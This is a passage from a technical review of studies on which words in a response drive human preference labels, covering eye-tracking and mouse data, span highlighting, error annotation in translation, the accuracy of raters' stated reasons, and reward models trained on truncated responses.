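The three raters of a pair often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.25. If raters pick each side equally often, this means that two of them make the same choice about 62.5% of the time. The raters matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time. HH-RLHF's creators reported agreeing with their own annotators 63% of the time, and the earlier estimate of 0.2 bits per label used that rate.

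Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to re-read. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. A hard choice could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. The two groups read nearly the same share of the text (58% and 57%), so partial reading alone doesn't seem to explain why raters disagree.

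### Do raters who agree look at the same words?

If a few words decided most choices, raters who made the same choice might have dwelt on the same words. To test this, De Langis and colleagues listed the words on which each rater spent more than a very short time by that rater's standards. For every two raters who judged the same pair of responses, they divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no words. It averaged 0.16 for raters who agreed and 0.13 for those who disagreed, a difference that was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

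Suppose each rater's list has 50 words. Two raters then share about 14 words at an index of 0.16, and between 11 and 12 at an index of 0.13. So raters who agreed shared two or three more words than raters who disagreed. We would expect about that difference if everyone who agreed had focused on the same few decisive words, but it is also small enough to be noise.

It is not even clear that the overlap is higher than chance. If two raters each pick a random fraction $f$ of the words, the expected index is approximately

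$$J \approx \frac{f^2}{2f - f^2} = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

Random lists would give 0.16 if they covered 28% of the words and 0.38 if they covered 55%, the average coverage of responses. De Langis and colleagues report neither the size of the lists nor a chance baseline, so 0.16 could be above or below chance.

The low index is evidence that raters don't all concentrate on the same small set of words and pass over the rest. If they did, the index would be close to 1. It also means that one rater's list is a poor guide to another's, even when they make the same choice. Raters could still share a set of decisive words. Three such words could easily be among the 14 in common, and they would have little effect on the index because it counts every word equally. Two raters can also make the same choice for different reasons.

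### An eye tracker in the laboratory

An eye tracker lets people read ordinary, unblurred text. Readers' eyes pause on a word for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Researchers call each pause a fixation. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people 60 times a second. Software assigned each fixation to the nearest word and corrected for drift, in which the recorded position slips to the line above or below.

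The prompts and responses came from OASST1, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each prompt, the researchers took the two responses furthest apart in the original ranking. Each participant judged responses to 30 prompts and could skip topics they knew too little about. They read and rated the two responses one after the other, then chose between them. The responses averaged 58 words, less than half the length of those in PreferRead.

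Participants may have read some of the 51% of words they never fixated. According to research summarised in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people reading left to right take in visual information from 3 or 4 letter spaces to the left of a fixation to 14 or 15 to the right. A reader of "Canberra, not Sydney" can therefore take in "not" without looking straight at it.

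Participants spent longer per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations) was 0.20 for total reading time, 0.18 for the length of the first fixation and 0.17 for the number of fixations. In the 107 pairs that three participants judged, the effects were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.25. Values around 0.2 are conventionally considered small.

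Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original dataset's labels, which matched their participants' own choices only 58% of the time. In the other 42% of trials, the reader preferred the "rejected" response. If reading time depended only on the reader's own preference, these mismatches would cancel most of the effect, leaving only 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 of it. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations would then require a true effect of about 1.25, which seems implausibly large. Something in the texts themselves is a likelier explanation.

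A further analysis of the same responses supports this. The researchers used a model that predicts reading times from text alone, and it also predicted longer reading times for the rejected responses. The effect was 0.12 for total reading time and 0.22 for the first fixation, though neither was significant in the smaller set of 107 pairs. Long words can't explain this, because the chosen responses had slightly longer words on average. The chosen responses were also longer overall, and people may read faster per word when there is more text.

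Lopez-Cardona and colleagues then compared human reading with attention in language models. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal representation of other tokens. For each response, they ranked the words by attention weight and by reading time, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They reported the correlation for each model's best layer, which makes every model look closer to human readers than an average layer would.

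Models such as BERT, which process a text in both directions, correlated more strongly with human reading than models that generate text from left to right. Training on preferences did not consistently strengthen the correlation. The base version of Llama 3.1 generally correlated more strongly than both the instruction-tuned version and a reward model built on Llama 3.1. The three reward models tested came closer to human reading when they processed the prompt together with the response, as the participants had.

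Comparing raters' reading times with a reward model's attention weights gives weak evidence about whether the model relies on the right words. Reading time partly reflects how difficult the text is, and a token can have a large attention weight but little effect on the final score. A model could use the words that decided raters' choices even if its attention weights correlate poorly with their reading times.

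### Webcams and mouse traces

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes IFLLM, a dataset collected in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use than either of those experiments. Online workers chose topics from Wikipedia and asked one or two language models at least three questions of their own about each. Software used webcam images to estimate where the workers were looking, and the website recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. Workers scored each response when they used one model, and chose between side-by-side responses when they used two.

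The paper's worker and task counts may not be consistent. The abstract gives 59 workers and 1,336 multi-turn questions. In the main text, 83 workers complete 641 tasks with one response and 695 with two, again 1,336 in total. The researchers then remove 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks. That leaves 59 workers, but if 1,336 was the total before the removal, only about 1,210 tasks should remain. Whichever count is right, 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the averages depend heavily on a small group.

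On average, workers gave more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. Their gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but on the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few lines in the left-hand one. They also got through the left-hand response faster. Workers quickly reached the end of a short response and then went back over it, while in a long one they stayed near the beginning and moved on slowly.

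Few individuals behaved like the average. Chang and colleagues grouped the gaze traces by shape and found that some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then returned to earlier text, and others barely read the response at all. Individual traces contained a lot of back-and-forth movement, and the same worker could read quite differently from one question to the next.

The researchers tried to predict which response a worker preferred. Models trained only on the text were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing, partly because the responses came from strong language models and seldom contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, was right 64.2% of the time when it also used gaze and mouse data. Its accuracy fell to 62.7% without the gaze data and to 60.9% without the mouse data.

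The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues used all the data, including the preference labels, to pick the 50 most useful features, and only then split it into training and test sets, so the test labels had already influenced the choice of features. A random forest that used every feature, and so skipped this selection, reached 60.7%.

Most of the behavioural features described how long workers spent on each response, how far they got and where in it they were at different times, and none identified a particular word. The improvement therefore shows that people read differently when they like a response, which helps in guessing the label but is little evidence of which words led to it. The mouse data are also harder to interpret because workers had to put the mouse over a long response to scroll through it, and the instructions encouraged them to move the mouse to wherever they were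 looking, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

### Which response gets more attention

At first sight the three studies contradict one another about rejected responses.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | How often raters returned to a response | More often to the chosen one |
| de Langis and colleagues | Number of words skipped | More in the rejected one |
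| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Reading time per word | Longer in the rejected one |
| Chang and colleagues | Time on a response and furthest point reached | More time on the preferred one, and further into it |

These results can all be true because the total time a rater spends on a response is the number of words read multiplied by the average time per word. Suppose a rater reads 126 words of the chosen response at 300 milliseconds each and 104 words of the rejected one at 330 milliseconds each. The rejected response takes 10% longer per word but less time in total, 34.3 seconds compared with 37.8. If the rater then goes back to check the chosen response, the gap in total time grows.

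"Chosen" also refers to the reader's own choice in PreferRead and IFLLM, but to the original volunteers' ranking in OASST-ETC. Someone with two long responses side by side can abandon one and turn to the other, whereas OASST-ETC participants saw one short response at a time and rated it before moving on. Because of these differences, the claim that raters pay more attention to the response they prefer can't be called true or false without specifying the measure.

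### From looking to deciding

People look longer at words that are hard to read. In the laboratory data, the correlation between a word's length and its total reading time was 0.43. A long drug name or a clumsy phrase can therefore hold a rater's gaze without affecting the choice. One rater in PreferRead, comparing answers about what to mix into beef patties, dwelt on the statement that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", and then chose the response that contained it. The phrase may have amused the rater, or counted against a response that won for other reasons. The recording fits either story. (When raters deliberately mark a span, they at least express a view that it mattered.)

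Omissions are a harder problem for gaze records, because a rater can't look at a missing fact. In Zhao's medical example, the shorter answer may lose because it omits a caveat, but none of its words corresponds to the omission. The rater may look at the caveat in the cautious answer, but a doctor who knows it well might read it in a moment and notice just as quickly that the other answer lacks it. The gaze record would then give little weight to the most important difference between the answers.

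A rater's preference can also affect how much they read. Chang and colleagues explain their results by saying that people who like a response tend to finish it. In that case, raters read the last words of the preferred response because they have already more or less decided.

Gaze data is more useful for ruling words out than for showing which ones mattered. If a rater never uncovers the last paragraph of a blurred response, its wording can't have influenced that rater's choice, although its visible length still might have. Some words recorded as unread may have been read, because PreferRead's 160-millisecond threshold discards brief glimpses and an eye tracker misses words that readers see in their peripheral vision. But long unread passages at the ends of responses are still informative, since DPO updates their tokens along with the rest.

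All three studies observed people reading fixed texts, so none of them could test whether changing a word would have changed the choice.

### Gaze as an input to reward models

Some researchers have put gaze to practical use without settling what it measures. In 2024, Kiegeland and colleagues published a method for generating DPO data that a review, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), identifies as the first attempt to combine gaze with explicit preferences. Later that year, in *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues gave gaze information directly to a reward model. Their method, GazeReward, converts reading measures for each token, such as total reading time, into vectors, then either adds them to the text's vectors or places them in front of those vectors.

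Adding gaze information raised accuracy on both datasets. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, accuracy rose from 65.5% to as much as 71.5% on OASST1, and from 53.3% to as much as 62.4% on HelpSteer2, another collection of rated responses. The test sets were small, at 416 and 364 pairs, and the higher figures are the best of several variants. However, every reported variant beat the version without gaze.

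In these experiments, a separate model predicted the reading times, and nobody tracked the raters' eyes. The model was trained on recordings of people reading other texts, and it made its predictions from the same prompt and response that the reward model received. The predictions for a given text were the same whoever the rater was and whatever the rater looked at, so they can't add any information about the choice that the text does not already contain.

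Predicted reading times can still help a network use the text better. The reward models were trained on only about 6,000 pairs, so the gaze predictor may supply useful knowledge about which words are long, rare or surprising. The extra inputs and parameters might also help for reasons unrelated to reading. Shuffling the predicted reading times among the tokens and checking whether the gain disappears could separate these explanations.

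Lee and colleagues started from GazeReward and changed where the reading time goes. Since readers take in words around the one they fixate, the researchers spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The share passed from token $j$ to token $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far the time spreads. Training the reward model also sets two values of $\sigma$, one for each side. With Llama 3 8B on OASST1, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, averaged over six runs. The 69.2% already includes gaze, so the increase measures the effect of spreading it out. The learned spread was wider on the right (3.47 tokens) than on the left (0.80), as in human reading.

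The resemblance to human vision mattered little for accuracy. A version with the same spread on both sides reached 74.2%, and on HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the values makes training more stable, because a single badly predicted token can no longer have a large effect. The reward model did better with blurred positions than with exact ones. This suggests that the predicted reading times did not accurately locate the words that determined the choice, since blurring accurate positions should have lost information.

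Recorded behaviour can also help with training. Chang and colleagues used their reward models to label preference pairs, trained eight small language models on those pairs with a variant of DPO, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Scores rose from their levels before preference training by an average of 0.12 points with a text-only reward model and 0.35 with one that also used mouse data. Adding webcam gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate. Training on the workers' explicit choices gave a gain of 0.11, but it used a different variant of DPO that could not weight pairs by confidence.

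In all of these methods, gaze or mouse data affect only the score or label of a whole response. For models that write code, *EyeMulator* (2025) uses gaze as token-level feedback within DPO. It maps eye-tracking data from 27 programmers onto elements of a program's syntax, and the result influences which tokens get more of the update. A symbol could therefore receive extra credit just because programmers found it confusing and stared at it.

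## What raters mark when asked to point to the text

Unlike a gaze record, a highlight shows the rater's opinion of the text. It also marks where in the text training can assign a reward.

### Marking defined errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, set the pattern for training language models on such marks. They recruited 15 online workers through a qualification test. For each question, a worker read some Wikipedia passages and an answer written by T5-large, a small language model, and highlighted the errors in the answer. The researchers had defined three categories of error, and they later assigned each category a unit of text and measured how often two workers agreed about a unit.

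| Error | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The units came from a check on 300 answers that two workers marked independently. The workers rarely highlighted exactly the same text, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Expanding each highlight to the sentence or part of a sentence around it removed most of the disagreement.

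These percentages include agreement by chance. About 75% of the answers lacked some information, so two workers labelling at random with that frequency would agree 62.5% of the time. Correcting for this turns 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.60. About half the sentence parts in the training data contained irrelevant or repetitive text, so 83% agreement there gives a kappa of roughly 0.66. Both kappas are well above the 0.25 that de Langis and colleagues measured for choices between whole responses, though their task and raters were different.

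Wu and colleagues also had the same workers compare whole answers, and report that the workers agreed less on these than on any of the three error categories. They attribute the difference to the categories' more concrete definitions. A reward model trained on the comparisons predicted held-out choices 57.2% of the time, while the reward model for missing information reached 70.9%. But the second model had an easier target, because a formula generated its training pairs by comparing answers with a worker's corrected version.

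A worker took about six minutes per question either to mark and correct the errors in one answer or to compare four answers with one another, which gives six pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

To use the marks, the researchers trained one reward model for each category and gave the policy a reward at the end of each unit. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

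$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the error categories and $j$ over the units of text for that category. $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in a unit, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. $R_k$ is the reward model's score for the unit. For irrelevance and factual errors, it is +1 if the reward model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. $w_k$ is the weight of the category, which was 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the initial model.

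The paper illustrates this with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence claims that it takes longer, which is relevant but false, so it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, and scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A single score for the whole answer would not show this difference. But the −0.2 is assigned to the last token of the first sentence, although the mistake is in the word "longer". How much of the penalty reaches that word depends on PPO's value model.

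In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, the policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance than one trained on comparisons. Its answers were more complete on 39 questions, less complete on 19, and tied on the rest, which probably reflects a real difference. Judges preferred its answers overall on 61 questions and the other policy's on 49, a gap that chance could easily produce.

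The two policies' reward models used the same 2,800 or so questions and about the same amount of labour, so the comparison is fairly even. But it doesn't measure the value of location alone, because the marks also recorded what kind of error each span contained, and the reward for completeness relied on the workers' corrections.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of where the reward is given. The researchers trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity detector in place of human raters. One policy received a single reward for the finished text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. As in the redistribution by $\Phi$, the intermediate scores cancel, so the same policy is optimal under both rewards.

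Even so, the policy with sentence rewards learned faster and ended less toxic. The most toxic of four samples had an average toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward and 0.192 before training. Placing the reward near its cause can therefore help an algorithm learn even when it doesn't change what counts as a good text. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned each run separately and ended up with a drift penalty three times as strong for the single reward.

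A highlight shows where a fault is but not how much it matters compared with another fault, so Wu and colleagues had to choose the reward weights themselves. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from about 110 words to 75 and made answers less factual and less complete. When they removed the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. A rater who picks one of two flawed answers weighs their faults against each other, even if the label doesn't show how.

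### Marking anything liked or disliked

In a December 2025 study of fine-tuning with human feedback on text spans, annotators could mark more than errors. They imagined sending a query to an assistant that had retrieved one document, such as a news article, restaurant review or scientific paper. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each. Annotators highlighted text they liked in green and text they disliked in red, and each highlight opened a list of possible reasons. They then chose the better response.

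The researchers did not say how many spans to mark. They told annotators to choose the size of each span by imagining that they were directing another person's attention to what they liked or disliked, so that the person could check it as quickly as possible.

Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response across 277 responses. The imbalance may reflect how people read, or it may reflect the quality of responses from a small model.

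The study's totals are 1,448 spans and about 115,000 highlighted words. The number of spans fits the averages, since 5.2 × 277 is 1,440. The number of words is harder to believe. It implies 79 words per span and 415 highlighted words per response, which would cover most or all of a typical chatbot answer. Overlapping highlights may explain some of the excess, because annotators could like the content of a passage and dislike its style. The total may instead be a count of characters, in which case an average span has about 13 words.

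A 79-word span is a paragraph and a 13-word span is a clause or short sentence, so both are much longer than a single decisive word. Many of the listed reasons, such as being too wordy, one-sided or generic, describe qualities that no single word can have. But not every word in a highlight necessarily mattered to the rater. Someone who objects to "Sydney" may well highlight the whole sentence because a sentence is easier for another person to check.

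### From highlights to preference pairs

The researchers turned the disliked spans into training data by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite them one at a time, from left to right. At each step the model received the whole response, the highlights and the annotator's reasons, and it produced a complete new version of about the same length with one disliked span rewritten. In a response about a review of a nacho restaurant, the edits removed a stock phrase about "closer analysis" and expanded a thin remark on the ratio of toppings to chips.

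A response with five disliked spans gives a chain of six versions, $a^0, a^1, \dots, a^5$. Each neighbouring pair becomes a preference pair, with the later version as the chosen response. Under DPO, only the edit and the text after it affect the update. The pairs are nearly minimal, although the model could also adjust the surrounding sentences to keep the response coherent.

Human judges then compared responses from the trained models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The model trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1465 and the one trained on stepwise edits 1634. An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry score in different units, so the gap gives an expected win rate:

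$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1634-1465)/400}} \approx 0.73$$

The researchers estimated the uncertainty by refitting the ratings to 1,000 random resamplings of the prompts. They kept all the judgements about a prompt together because those judgements are not independent.

A 73% win rate is a large gain, but finer credit may not be the cause. In an ordinary comparison, the chosen response is only the better of two attempts by the same small model. In the chain, the model has revised the chosen response using a person's written complaints. The policy therefore trains on better text, and might have improved even without information about where the edits were. The two models also differed before preference training began.

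A comparison with complete rewrites is fairer, since these also give the policy improved text to learn from. Stepwise edits also did better than complete rewrites. But a chain of edits yields several pairs per response, and more pairs could help by themselves, although the researchers say that marking even one span per response can work well. To isolate the effect of location, an experiment would have to train the same starting model on the same original and final texts, with an equal number of pairs, and change only whether each pair differs in one place or in many.

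### Why the two studies disagree about agreement

In the 2025 study, annotators agreed on overall choices with a kappa of 0.47. That means two annotators made the same choice about 73% of the time, if they picked each side equally often. They barely agreed on exact spans. Wu and colleagues instead found better agreement on marks than on choices.

Much of the contrast comes from how the studies define agreement. In both studies, annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words. If one annotator highlights "Sydney" and another highlights "is Sydney, of course", they may have the same objection even though their highlights don't match exactly. Wu and colleagues would have counted this as agreement because both highlights fall in the same sentence.

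Their agreement percentages also include all the text that neither worker marked. Two workers who both leave nine good sentences unmarked but disagree about the tenth agree 90% of the time. Measures based only on highlights don't count those nine sentences as agreement.

The instructions also differed. In one task, every worker had to decide whether each sentence contradicted a supplied passage, which is a question with a fairly definite answer. In the other, annotators could mark anything, so one might stop after the two most annoying passages while another might be annoyed by different ones. Both could still reject the same response. Near-zero agreement on spans could therefore mean that annotators reached the same verdict for different reasons, or that they had the same reasons but highlighted them differently.

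### Evidence from translation

Machine translation evaluators have worked on this problem for longer, and with better-trained raters. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional marks each error in a translation and gives it a category and a severity. The usual formula subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method, raters mark errors and their severity without categorizing them, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.

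Even professionals with detailed guidelines often mark different text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares three independent rounds of MQM marks on translations from English to German and Chinese to English. It reports F1 scores, which combine the shares of each annotator's marks that the other also made, and range from 0 for no marks in common to 1 for identical marks.

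| What had to match | F1 between human annotators |
|---|---|
| Any overlap between two marks | 0.51 |
| Overlap, and both called the error major | 0.45 |
| Overlap, and both called it a mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Overlap, and both called the error minor | 0.33 |
| Overlap, and both called the wording awkward | 0.19 |

Annotators agreed less on awkward wording than on mistranslation, as one would expect if firm criteria improve agreement. Separate ESA data on translations into Egyptian Arabic provide an extreme case. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators had instructions to give any translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. Agreement on scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.90. For nearly all other language pairs it was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

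The annotation procedure also affects agreement. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports span-level alphas from 0.44 to 0.88 across four translation directions and attributes these good results to a two-round annotation process.

A low F1 can mean that annotators disagree about what is wrong, or that each misses things the others would agree are errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, provide strong evidence that annotators overlook errors. They gave 13 professional translators unlimited time to mark errors in English–Russian translations that an earlier campaign had already annotated. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds in the earlier campaign, and found 4.66 errors where the earlier annotators had found 0.65.

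The new marks covered 90% of the old ones, while the old marks covered only 21% of the new. This gives an F1 of about 0.34, roughly the level that studies of professional translators often report. Two annotators can therefore have a low F1 even if one accepts nearly everything the other marked. Some of the extra errors were major, as the number of major errors rose from 0.22 to 1.74 per segment.

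Time and qualifications seem to explain most of the increase in marked errors. The new protocol that Popov and colleagues' translators used has finer grades of severity, which might have encouraged more marking, but an in-house group using the ordinary ESA protocol also found 3.34 errors per segment, in about two and a half minutes.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea by showing professional translators someone else's marks. When these translators had marked separately, they had agreed with an F1 of 0.31 to 0.35, counted by character. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, most looked right to them: they kept 62% to 67% unchanged, deleted 21% to 25% and altered the rest. They also added more than half as many new marks as the colleague had made.

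Reviewers may also keep a mark out of politeness or haste. To measure this, Riley and colleagues planted false marks on randomly chosen words that no annotator had objected to. Reviewers left 13% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and a few reviewers accounted for much of the total. Reviewers therefore kept some real marks out of politeness or haste, but probably not most of them. Substantial disagreement remained after the review, with agreement between reviewed sets of marks below 0.40.

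Annotators don't reproduce their own marks reliably either. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, asked annotators to mark the same documents again two months later. Only 29.3% of the errors overlapped at all with one the same person had marked before. (The paper's text attributes this figure to MQM annotators, but the table's caption names ESA.) Riley and colleagues' translators kept more than 80% of their earlier marks when they saw them again. People can fail to repeat a mark they would still agree with, so an unmarked word is weak evidence that the rater had no objection to it.

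An annotator's overall score can reflect an error that the annotator doesn't mark. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with a random sequence of words, turning one sentence into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the inserted words only 56% of the time. In at least 30% of cases, the score fell even though the annotator hadn't marked the error, though some of those drops may be chance variation in the scores.

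The same study compared annotators' overall scores with scores calculated from their marks, using an earlier high-quality MQM campaign as the reference. For one group of annotators, the correlation with the reference was 0.227 for overall scores and 0.170 for scores calculated from marks. For the other group, the correlations were 0.250 and 0.236. Adding up the marks with a fixed formula therefore lost some of what the annotators knew about quality, though very little in the second group.

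Collecting marks from several people reduces the problem. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) uses up to six sets of marks per language and scores each token by the number of annotators who marked it. Automatic error detectors correlated better with these counts as the number of annotators grew. With a single annotator, the detectors' ranking could depend on who that annotator was. The counts also show whether every annotator marked a word or only one did.

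### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even if every rater marked the same sentence and gave the same reason, they could all be wrong about what caused their preference. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people asked to explain a judgement often don't observe its causes. Instead, they look for something that would plausibly produce such a judgement and report that.

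One of their experiments is close to span marking. They had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full passage, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. All rated the passage's emotional impact. The researchers then asked how each description had affected that impact, or would have affected it if included.

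Of the students who had read the description of the crib, 86% said it had increased the text's impact. Yet removing either description changed the average rating by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Students who had not read the descriptions predicted almost exactly the effects the others reported, so reading the text seems to have given people no advantage in explaining their response to it.

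A second experiment suggests how raters' marks could reverse cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked the accent more, although it was essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking the teacher had affected their opinion of the accent, and said the accent had made them like the teacher less. A rater who has already decided against a response might find fault with its phrasing in the same way.

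People can also miss a cause completely. In a third experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. The order or length of responses could affect preference data in the same way, and raters' highlights would not reveal these effects.

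Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some subjects may have said what they guessed the experimenter wanted to hear, or avoided an answer that sounded silly, and that an unnoticed influence could have had a real but smaller effect than the reason a subject gave. Critics later objected that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found that subjects had some access to the causes of their judgements.

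Recent evidence is more favourable to raters. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

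General knowledge about what people want in a home could produce some of that accuracy, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. To test this, Morris and colleagues paid other people to work out a participant's weights from that participant's choices. These observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore knew something about their own choices that an observer could not infer.

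About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, such as deciding on one attribute alone.

The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Morris and colleagues listed the possible causes, varied them independently and told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Listed attributes meet both conditions. A false statement that "Sydney" is the capital is also a noticeable and plausible reason to reject an answer, so a rater's explanation is probably trustworthy in that case. It is probably less trustworthy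 when the rater has only a vague impression that one response is more helpful.

A chatbot response, however, doesn't come with a list of nine attributes, so the rater first has to decide which features of several hundred words might have mattered. Morris and colleagues' weights also describe a person's habits over 100 choices, and someone could know those habits well yet misidentify what decided a particular choice.

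The experiment with *Rabbit, Run* tests whether a passage affects readers' judgments by removing it and seeing whether new readers judge the text differently. The edit chains in the 2025 study are nearly suited to the same test, since neighbouring versions differ mainly in one disliked span. The training method assumes that the later version is better because the edit responds to a complaint. Asking new raters to choose between the two versions, without showing them the highlight, would test whether the marked text had affected the original preference.

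## How much of the choice can be predicted from part of the text

Hiring new raters is expensive, but researchers can use the many choices recorded in existing datasets. They can remove part of each response, keep the original label and measure how well a model still predicts which response won. Guessing is right half the time, and accuracy on complete responses is the practical ceiling because raters disagree too often for any model to predict every label. If a model predicts 68% of the labels from complete responses and 59% from fragments, the fragments preserve half of its 18-point improvement over guessing.

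Researchers can shorten the responses in the training data to see whether a model can learn general preferences from fragments. They can also shorten the responses in the test data, which shows whether a fragment is enough to predict one rater's choice.

Truncating the two texts of a pair can remove the part where they differ. In HH-RLHF, the two texts share a conversation and differ only in the final reply. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a predictor that received only the first 384 tokens of each text. In 8.1% of the test pairs, the truncated texts were identical, nearly always because the replies differed only after the cut. Excluding those pairs raised the measured accuracy from 56.5% to 61.5%.

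### Training on the beginning of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained some on complete pairs of responses and others on pairs in which they kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each response. They tested every reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with an agreed better answer, apparently without cutting the benchmark's answers. The table gives total accuracy in percent.

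| Training data | Complete | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Discarding half of every response barely lowered overall accuracy, and raised it on RLHFlow. With only a quarter kept, accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 3 points on SHP and by about 10 on UltraFeedback and RLHFlow.

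Language models wrote the responses in the other datasets, so the strong openings might have been a by-product of generating text token by token. Qi and colleagues therefore added SHP, in which Reddit users supplied both the answers and the preferences, and found the same pattern.

UltraFeedback also rates responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Averaged over these qualities, accuracy on UltraFeedback's own test pairs was 88% with complete responses and 88% with the first half. It was still 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. (The paper's text describes cutting the training data here, while the table's caption describes cutting the data used for evaluation.)

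The results for DPO were similar. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a baseline model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of about 800 prompts. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before training and 24.9% after training on complete pairs. It was 25.2% after training on the first half of each response, 24.9% with the first 40%, 23.5% with the first third and 21.1% with the first quarter. The differences between complete responses, half and 40% are far too small to be meaningful on a test of this size, but a quarter was evidently too little, since the entire gain disappeared.

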